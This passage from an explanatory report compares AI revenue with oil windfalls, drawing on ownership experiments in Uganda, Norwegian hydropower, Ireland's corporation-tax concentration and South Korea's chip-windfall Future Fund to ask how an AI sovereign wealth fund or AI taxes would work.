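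*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019) offers the other explanation, that Ghanaians and Ugandans feel all public money is theirs, wherever it comes from. If so, citizens of a badly run oil state may want to punish politicians but lack the power to do it.

### Whether a sense of ownership can replace taxes

If taxes work by making people feel that the budget is theirs, a government or a campaign group might be able to create that feeling about oil money. *Owning It* (de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a game in Kampala, Uganda.

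One player, the leader, received a fund of 10 units and chose how much of it to pay another player, the citizen. In one version, the citizen earned 10 units and paid 5 in tax, which the researchers doubled to make the fund. In the others, the citizen earned 5 units, paid no tax, and was told the fund came from oil, aid or an unspecified grant, so the citizen had 5 units left in every version. Before learning how much the leader had chosen to pay, the citizen stated the smallest payment they would accept. If the leader paid less, the citizen gave up 1 unit and the leader lost 4.

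The citizens played each round with a different leader, so punishing a leader could not get them a better deal. On average they demanded between 4.3 and 5.4 of the 10 units, depending on the version. The table shows how much the researchers could raise that demand among the 1,032 people who played as citizens.

| What happened to the citizen | Rise in smallest acceptable payment (units) |
|---|---|
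| Paid half of their earnings in tax | 0.42 |
| Heard that 5 units of the oil money were their own share | 0.44 |
| Heard that 5 units of the aid money were their own share | 0.40 |
| Heard only that oil money belongs to all Ugandans | about 0 |

Telling citizens their personal share of the money worked as well as taxing them, even though they never held the money. Telling them that oil belonged to the whole nation had no effect. This is a discouraging sign for constitutional provisions like Iraq's, which makes all Iraqis the owners of the oil, and a more encouraging one for a published dividend formula.

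The researchers then tried something similar with 2,514 people across Uganda. They told some of them how much oil or aid money their village and household would have received if the government had divided it equally, a scheme the researchers compare to Alaska's. Each person also planned how to spend the household's share. The analysis focused on household heads. Among them, the exercise clearly strengthened the feeling that the money was theirs, by about a third of a standard deviation (a common measure of how much people's answers vary).

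But it hardly changed what they did. Their willingness to contact officials, pay for information about spending or choose an anti-corruption group for a donation rose by no more than 0.04 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. People who had felt powerless before the interview seemed to become more active, by about 0.2 standard deviations, and more confident people slightly less so, but neither result is statistically firm. De la Cuesta and colleagues suggest that learning how much money the government has may dishearten some people, which would cancel out the effect of feeling that they own it.

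A sense of ownership may also be harder to create for windfalls than the game suggests. In a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, people's sense of ownership was easier to strengthen for taxes than for windfalls (Alvarado 2024). Many Peruvians knew little about the taxes they paid, which weakened their sense of ownership over tax money too.

All these experiments measured what people did within minutes or hours, and most of the actions required little of them. None tracked whether a government behaved better afterwards. None paid people a real dividend every year either, so they can't show whether a regular payment would make citizens more watchful or only more interested in the size of the payment, as some Alaskans appear to be.

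### Whether strong democracies have lost accountability to oil

Researchers agree most about countries with weak institutions or autocratic governments. Many who doubt that resources slow growth on average still accept that the effect depends on how well a country is governed when the money arrives. Masi and Ricciuti, whose study Drago and Laine cite, found that the effect of oil discoveries on democracy depends on the same thing. Researchers agree far less about countries like Norway, Canada and the United States, partly because so few of them have had much oil relative to their size.

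American states are one of the few larger samples. Ellis Goldberg, Erik Wibbels and Eric Mvukiyehe studied them from 1929 to 2002 and found that states dependent on resources grew more slowly and had less competitive elections. But Texas and Louisiana, two of the largest oil producers, were also in the segregated South, where one-party rule lasted for much of that time and had more to do with denying Black citizens the vote than with oil. Alberta's 44 years under one party are also hard to interpret. Oil money allowed its governments to keep taxes low, which may have satisfied voters or made them less demanding, and the election results would look the same either way.

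The most careful evidence comes from Norway, though it concerns hydropower instead of oil. Some Norwegian municipalities receive large revenues from hydroelectric plants because they happen to have steep rivers and heavy rain. A 2015 study by Lars-Erik Borge, Pernille Parmer and Ragnar Torvik used these differences in geography to compare how efficiently municipalities turned spending into services. Richer municipalities were less efficient, but a krone of hydropower income reduced efficiency no more than a krone of tax revenue did.

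This suggests that even a very well-run democracy wastes some money when it has a lot, and that the amount matters more than the source. It fits the Brazilian results, where larger grants led to more corruption, better than it fits Martínez's finding that Colombian towns used taxes better than royalties. Norwegian voters may be good at watching every kind of income. The national government also sets standards for Norwegian municipalities and checks their accounts, but nobody does that for the national government.

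Two younger democracies have depended on resources more heavily than Norway has. Timor-Leste, which became independent in 2002, has paid for most of its budget with oil and gas money for nearly two decades, and its voters have replaced their government several times. Botswana has held regular elections since 1966, and diamonds have supplied a third or more of its government's revenue for much of that time. One party won every election until 2024, when it lost after a slump in diamond sales. Diamond money may have kept the party in power for decades, or voters may have supported it because it governed well and turned against it when the economy did badly.

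## Whether AI revenue would behave like oil revenue

Nearly all the research on windfalls concerns oil, minerals or government grants. Some critics of an AI fund think this research has little bearing on AI, because AI companies are private, can move to another country and may never earn a lasting rent. These critics would tax AI companies much like any others.

Ireland and South Korea already collect large sums from technology companies' profits, and their experience only partly supports the critics. Both countries collected the money easily through ordinary taxes, but it comes from a few companies, it may not last, and politicians have had trouble saving it.

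### The case for ordinary taxes

The opinion site UnHerd finds the case for public ownership far more persuasive for oil than for AI, because oil in a basic sense belongs to the territory it comes from. A government that owns the ground can charge companies for permission to drill, but no government owns the knowledge in an AI model. Americans produced only some of that knowledge, yet they would receive all the money from a US fund.

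Bloomberg Law's *Alaska Is a Model for Taxing AI as an Extracted Natural Resource* argues the opposite, that developers extract human knowledge much as oil companies extract oil. It proposes a tax on each of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what the model has learned. But unlike oil, which is gone once burned, a book is still there after a developer trains a model on it. The proposed rates would also raise much less than the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars predicted in the article. At a millionth of a penny per parameter, a model with two trillion parameters would owe $20,000. Raising $100 million from that model would take a rate 5,000 times higher, which would give developers a good reason to build smaller models.

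Cameron argues that technology shares are the wrong asset for a fund that has to pay people every year. The 5 percent payout in the Sanders bill is roughly ten times what technology companies typically pay in dividends. At a yield of 0.5 percent, $7 trillion of shares would bring in $35 billion a year, or about $100 a person.

In *Just Say No to Bernie Sanders's AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the economist Dean Baker doubts that AI companies' shares will keep their value. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, was worth about 20 percent of US GDP at its peak, while Microsoft never reached 6 percent in the technology bubble of the late 1990s. Baker also expects Chinese competitors to be much cheaper. He prefers antitrust enforcement and a higher corporate tax on every industry, which companies would pay in non-voting shares, so a 25 percent rate would give the state a quarter of each company.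 His plan is therefore closer to a public fund than the article's title suggests, but the state would own part of the whole economy and have no say in running AI companies.

In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026) also call taxation the standard way to share private rewards. They point to Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on data centres' energy use and to proposals to tax tokens.

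*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) summarises the writer Dave Friedman's objections to token taxes. AI companies decide how their models divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without doing less work. Prices per token have also fallen about two-hundredfold a year. At that rate, a million tokens that cost $10 today would cost 5 cents in a year, and a fixed tax of $1 would be 20 times the price. A tax on domestic providers would also favour foreign ones. The IMF and the Brookings Institution have declined to recommend special taxes on AI and prefer broader taxes on capital or consumption.

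The ordinary corporate tax may suit AI better than it seems to. Korinek and Lockwood explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that companies can deduct depreciation and interest, which exempts much of the normal return on capital. The tax therefore falls largely on rent, as a resource rent tax does. But some of what looks like rent in a successful AI company is compensation for the risk of failure, as with the oil explorer in Boadway and Keen's example.

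### Oil and AI compared

The table compares oil and AI on the features that researchers have linked to the resource curse.

| Feature | Oil | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the source | Usually the state | Private companies |
| Ability to move | None | High for software and patents, low for data centres and chip factories |
| Companies paying most of the tax | Few | Few so far |
| Swings in revenue | Large | Large |
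| Jobs for each dollar of revenue | Few | Few |
| Other tax bases | Mostly survive | May shrink |

Private ownership makes it harder for a state to collect AI income, but it could also protect the state's politics from the harm that income can do. Andersen and Ross argue that oil did little to keep autocrats in power when Western companies kept most of the profit. If AI companies keep most of theirs, governments will have less money to misuse or share.

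AI developers' ability to move also weakens the obsolescing bargain. Unlike an oil company that has drilled its wells, a developer can transfer its patents to a subsidiary in another country without relocating its engineers. Data centres and chip factories are more like wells because they cost billions and stay where they are.

AI resembles oil more closely in how few companies supply the revenue and how much that revenue fluctuates. A government that gets much of its income from three companies has reason to please them, whatever they sell. A leading AI developer, like an oil field, can also generate enormous revenue with relatively few employees.

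### What would be left to tax

Norway can still collect most of its revenue outside the oil industry because oil doesn't replace the work of teachers or builders. AI might replace much of that work. If it did, a government would come to depend on AI income even without intending to.

Moderate automation would not go nearly that far. In the main scenario of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, wages in the European Union rise by 2.8 percent and governments collect more tax from them. But about €4.50 of every €100 of income shifts from workers to owners of capital. The average EU tax rate is 37 percent on labour income and just under 20 percent on capital income, so this shift loses governments nearly 80 cents of revenue for every €100 of income. Public budgets worsen by 0.87 percent of economic output if services grow with demand, and improve by 1.54 percent if services don't grow at all.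 Public services could still grow by 7.3 percent without adding to the deficit.

Korinek and Lockwood consider more extreme automation. In their model, the most a government can collect by taxing work depends on the share of national income that goes to workers, L, and on how strongly people cut their working hours when taxes rise, e:

maximum labour tax revenue, as a share of output = L / (1 + e × L)

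The table applies the formula with e at 0.5.

| Workers' share of income | Maximum revenue, share of output | Tax rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 49% | 75% |
| 30% | 26% | 87% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 95% |
| 1% | 1% | 99.5% |

No government is likely to set rates that high, so actual revenue would be lower at every level. The formula gives revenue only as a share of output, so the amount could still rise if AI made the economy much larger.

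Korinek and Lockwood think governments could then tax consumption, because even people who live on investments spend money. They calculate that the United States could replace all its taxes with a consumption tax of about 37.5 percent. This supports the critics' claim that governments already have the taxes they need. Many European countries already raise a good deal of money through VAT, so the change need not be very disruptive.

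A consumption tax would solve only part of the problem that Drago and Laine describe. If a government paid someone a $1,000 dividend and the person spent it all, a 37.5 percent tax added to prices would return $273 to the treasury. But that money came from the government, so it would gain nothing financially from having the person as a citizen. The tax would raise new money only from people with other income, who might mostly be the owners of AI companies. Governments could pay for schools this way, but they would still have lost their financial reason to do so.

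Even a consumption tax would raise little if a few owners, or AI systems acting for themselves, reinvested almost everything they earned. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that governments should then tax AI capital directly, at a rate that balances people's needs today against growth that would benefit people later. In their simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists commonly put at about 4 percent a year. That is between the 3 percent of its fund that Norway allows itself to spend and the 5 percent that Alaska withdraws.

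The best reason to start a fund before anyone knows how far AI will go is that its shares in AI companies would act as insurance. If AI disappoints, the shares will earn little, but people will still have jobs and pay tax on their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the shares should become valuable. Ordinary taxes can't provide this insurance because most rich countries rely on taxing wages, and that revenue would fall just when people needed help. The insurance works only if the fund owns shares in the companies that end up with the profits and a later government still pays out the money.

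### Ireland's three large taxpayers

Ireland has no oil wealth, but many American multinationals book profits there because its taxes are low. Its corporation tax receipts almost doubled between 2021 and 2024. They now make up about 22 percent of government revenue, nearly twice the average that Drago and Laine give for rich countries.

According to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Pre-Budget 2027 Statement* (2026), Apple, Microsoft and the drug company Eli Lilly likely paid almost half of Ireland's corporation tax in 2025. The council, an independent budget watchdog, could name them because new rules require many large companies to publish what they pay. Lilly paid €5.8 billion, or 18 percent of the total. Ireland's experience shows how a democracy handles profits that come from a few companies' patents and software and could move elsewhere. Because so much of the tax comes from a drug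 company, it can't show how a state would handle profits from AI specifically.

These profits can disappear for reasons unrelated to Ireland. Cronin (2026) estimates in *More concentration, more risk* that the same three groups paid the most tax from 2017 to 2022, until profits at one of them, a drug maker, fell sharply. Another drug company appears to have replaced it, largely because of worldwide demand for weight-loss medicines, so the Irish budget didn't suffer. Cronin warns that a failed product or a change in American tax policy could do more damage next time. The two technology companies among the three paid almost 40 percent of the tax in 2024, and the largest technology companies are spending heavily on AI without knowing whether the investment will pay off.

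Ireland's government expects a budget surplus of about €9 billion in 2026, but its finance department classes €20 billion of that year's corporation tax as possibly temporary. Without that money, Ireland would have a deficit of €11 billion at a time of record employment. The council projects that this underlying deficit will reach €21 billion in 2030.

Ireland passed a law in 2024 to save some of the windfall. Each year, the law puts 0.8 percent of GDP into the Future Ireland Fund, mainly to help with the cost of an ageing population, and €2 billion into a smaller fund for infrastructure, climate and nature. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council has to advise on whether the economy is weak enough to justify reducing the payments. In a letter to the finance minister in August 2026, the council found no reason to reduce them (Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, 2026).

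Ireland plans to save much less of its windfall, even though the law is in force and the government is following it. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026) compares the yearly surplus with corporation tax receipts.

| Year | Surplus as a share of corporation tax |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 37% |
| 2025 | 34% |
| 2026, forecast | 25% |
| 2028, forecast | 15% |
| 2029, forecast | 4% |
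| 2030, forecast | 13% |

From 2026 to 2030, Ireland would set aside only one euro in six. In 2029 it plans to add €17 billion to its savings funds, including the social insurance fund, from a surplus of about €2 billion, so it would have to borrow the rest. Venezuela also borrowed to make its required deposits. Ireland is much richer and can borrow more cheaply, but its rule has the same flaw, because the law sets how much must go into the funds without limiting other spending.

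The council wants Ireland to adopt its own spending rule and put it into law. The council's figures are hard to reconcile with Blöchliger and Jin's favourable view of Ireland's existing rule. Under the government's current plan, spending after allowing for tax changes would grow by 7.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2028, the fastest rate in the EU. Spending has also exceeded the budget in almost every normal year since 2014.

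Ireland also shows a mild version of a pattern found in Colombian towns, where governments with more royalties collected less in other taxes. Ireland's other revenue has fallen to a historically low share of national income, mostly because consumption taxes bring in relatively less, and the government plans another €1.5 billion of tax cuts for 2027. But the technology companies' employees pay a lot of income tax and VAT, so the government still has a financial reason to educate people and attract them to the country.

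### South Korea's chip windfall

South Korea's windfall comes more directly from AI, because Samsung Electronics and SK hynix make the memory chips that AI data centres need. Policy chief Kim Yong-beom cited Norway when proposing a citizen dividend in May 2026, but didn't claim that the state owned anything. Kim argued instead that the whole nation had spent half a century building the industrial base behind the profits, according to fnnews' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026). Kim conceded that Korea's situation differed in nature from Norway's.

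The next day, the Kospi, South Korea's main share index, fell by as much as 5.1 percent. It recovered some of the loss after Kim explained that the money would come from "excess tax revenue", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Korea Roils Market by Floating ‘Citizen Dividend’ From AI* (2026). This suggests that investors had feared a new levy on the companies. They were also worried about a labour dispute at Samsung, so Kim's post can't explain the whole fall. Still, governments that want to tax AI more heavily will have to plan for shareholders who can react within hours, much faster than an oil company can abandon a field.

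Park Su-young, an opposition member of parliament, objected that the chip industry is cyclical and that the companies would need their profits for investment. The 2023 slump supports his first point. Memory prices collapsed that year, SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won, and national tax revenue fell 56 trillion won short of the budget forecast, partly because of the chip slump. Others wanted the money for their own voters. Two weeks before Kim's post, the ruling-party politician Moon Geum-joo had demanded a share for farmers, who had lost out when trade agreements that helped South Korea's exporters opened its food market.

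South Korea's government dropped the idea of a dividend in favour of a fund. In July, CNA's *South Korea to create future fund from chip windfall to spur growth* (2026) reported that the fund would help pay for major national investment projects. In August, Jun's *Gov't to channel semiconductor tax windfall into Future Fund* (2026) described how it would work. The government would calculate a benchmark, which is what tax revenue would be if it grew at its average rate over the past decade, and put any forecast revenue above that into the fund. For example, if revenue was 400 trillion won last year and the average growth rate is 5 percent, the benchmark is 420 trillion. If the government expects 500 trillion, it puts 80 trillion into the fund. It can take money out in a later year when revenue falls below the benchmark.

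This resembles Chile's rule but relies on the government's own revenue forecast instead of outside experts. The boom could also raise the benchmark. If revenue grew by 5 percent a year for nine years and 50 percent in the tenth, the ten-year average would jump to 9.5 percent. A government that used the new average would save less and could withdraw more, even though nothing had made the higher revenue permanent.

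The plan also changes what local governments receive. They are entitled to 19.24 percent of domestic tax revenue. Jun reports that the percentage would stay the same but would no longer apply to money set aside for the fund. Nigeria's federal government reduced the oil states' income in the same way, by deducting money before applying their 13 percent share. In September the Korean government proposed putting 158.5 trillion won of windfall revenue into the fund. If all of that were excluded, local governments would receive about 30 trillion won less than under the old formula.

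Schools had a similar right to 20.79 percent under a system dating from 1972. The government planned to replace it with grants based on economic growth and the number of children, with a guarantee that the total would not fall from year to year. The savings would pay for nurseries, universities and adult education. Regional education officials protested, but a country with fewer children each year has a reasonable case for changing the formula.

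South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December 2026. According to the Korea Herald's *Future Fund expected to set sail with more than W200tr* (2026), the country's Future Fund should begin in 2027 with 201.5 trillion won, or about $152 billion. That is close to 4 million won per South Korean, but the plan includes no equal payment to citizens. The money is for young people, regional development, education and new industries, including AI. Unlike the foreign shares in Norway's fund, investments in Korean AI companies could lose value just as domestic tax revenue falls and the government wants to withdraw money.

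### Where the profits are now

While South Korea was deciding how to spend its chip windfall, AI model developers had much less profit to tax. According to Prospect, OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to have struggled to make a profit because they have taken in tens of billions of dollars in revenue but spent hundreds of billions on computers and energy. Anthropic reported a profit for the second quarter of 2026, but many industry watchers doubted the accounting. A dividend funded only by taxes on developers' profits would pay nothing in years when they weren't profitable.

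The seven largest American technology companies are all profitable, but Prospect points out that the profits don't come directly from AI, since Apple earns its money from phones and Microsoft from software. Nvidia is an exception because it sells chips to the whole AI industry, but some of its sales are financed by its own investments. In 2025 it agreed to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to buy millions of Nvidia's chips. If investors stopped financing AI developers, chip makers' profits would probably fall too, and so would the taxes that the South Korean government now plans to save.

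All this fits the critics' view that AI may earn no lasting rent, at least for developers, but it isn't conclusive, because an oil field also loses money while a company is drilling it. Developers could become very profitable once they slow their building, or competition could prevent that.

### Which country would collect the rent

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) divides the industry into companies that make the equipment, companies that own the data centres and companies that develop the models. These companies are often in different countries and have customers around the world, so which government gains most depends on who ends up with the profit.

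Suppose AI saves a German insurer €100 million a year and costs €30 million to provide, including a normal return for everyone involved. The remaining €70 million is rent. In the table, each country taxes the rent earned there at 20 percent, and only the division of the rent changes.

| Who keeps most of the rent | Chip maker's country | Developer's country | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer, which charges €90 million | €0 | €12 million | €2 million |
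| The chip maker, which takes €55 million of that as profit | €11 million | €1 million | €2 million |
| The insurer, because competition cuts the price to €35 million | €0 | €1 million | €13 million |

If chip makers keep most of the rent, the main winners will be the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which is home to the leading maker of chip-making machines. This scenario is the closest to what is happening now. Korinek and Lockwood note that taxing the rents of companies that produce computing power would raise money efficiently, but only a few governments could do it.

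If developers keep the AI windfall, most of the tax on it would probably go to the United States, or to China if Chinese developers win the market. It could also go wherever developers choose to book their profits. OpenAI already serves its EU customers through a company in Dublin, so some of the tax on its profits from a German insurer might go to Ireland.

*Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (2026) examines how developers could keep more of the value their models create. If a model helps to create a successful drug, the model's developer might earn only a fee for access, or might also get royalties or part ownership of the drug. Which of these it gets depends partly on who controls the other things needed to bring a drug to market, and drug companies already have the laboratories and sales staff.

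If users keep the rent, countries without AI companies can collect it through the taxes they already have. Insurers may have to compete by cutting premiums, which would pass the gain to their customers, and the state would tax it when those customers spent the money. Baker's cheap Chinese models would help users keep the rent. So might the public AI models that Sanders and Schneier want governments to run, following the example of Apertus, which Swiss public institutions developed. Apertus can't match the best commercial models, but a public model would only have to be good enough to limit what private companies could charge. If users did keep the rent, a fund that owned only AI developers would do badly, and the broader one that OpenAI proposes would do better.

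A country in Germany's position risks seeing the rent go abroad while its own workers lose their jobs. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* finds that when foreigners own the new machines, EU budgets can worsen even if governments provide no more services than before. A country can't easily tax profits earned elsewhere, but its fund can buy shares there, as Norway's does. If Germany owned 5 percent of both the chip maker and the developer, it would have a claim on part of the rent whichever of them earned it. In the example, though, that claim would be worth at most about €2.4 million a year after tax, compared with the €13 million Germany would collect if competition left the rent with the insurer.
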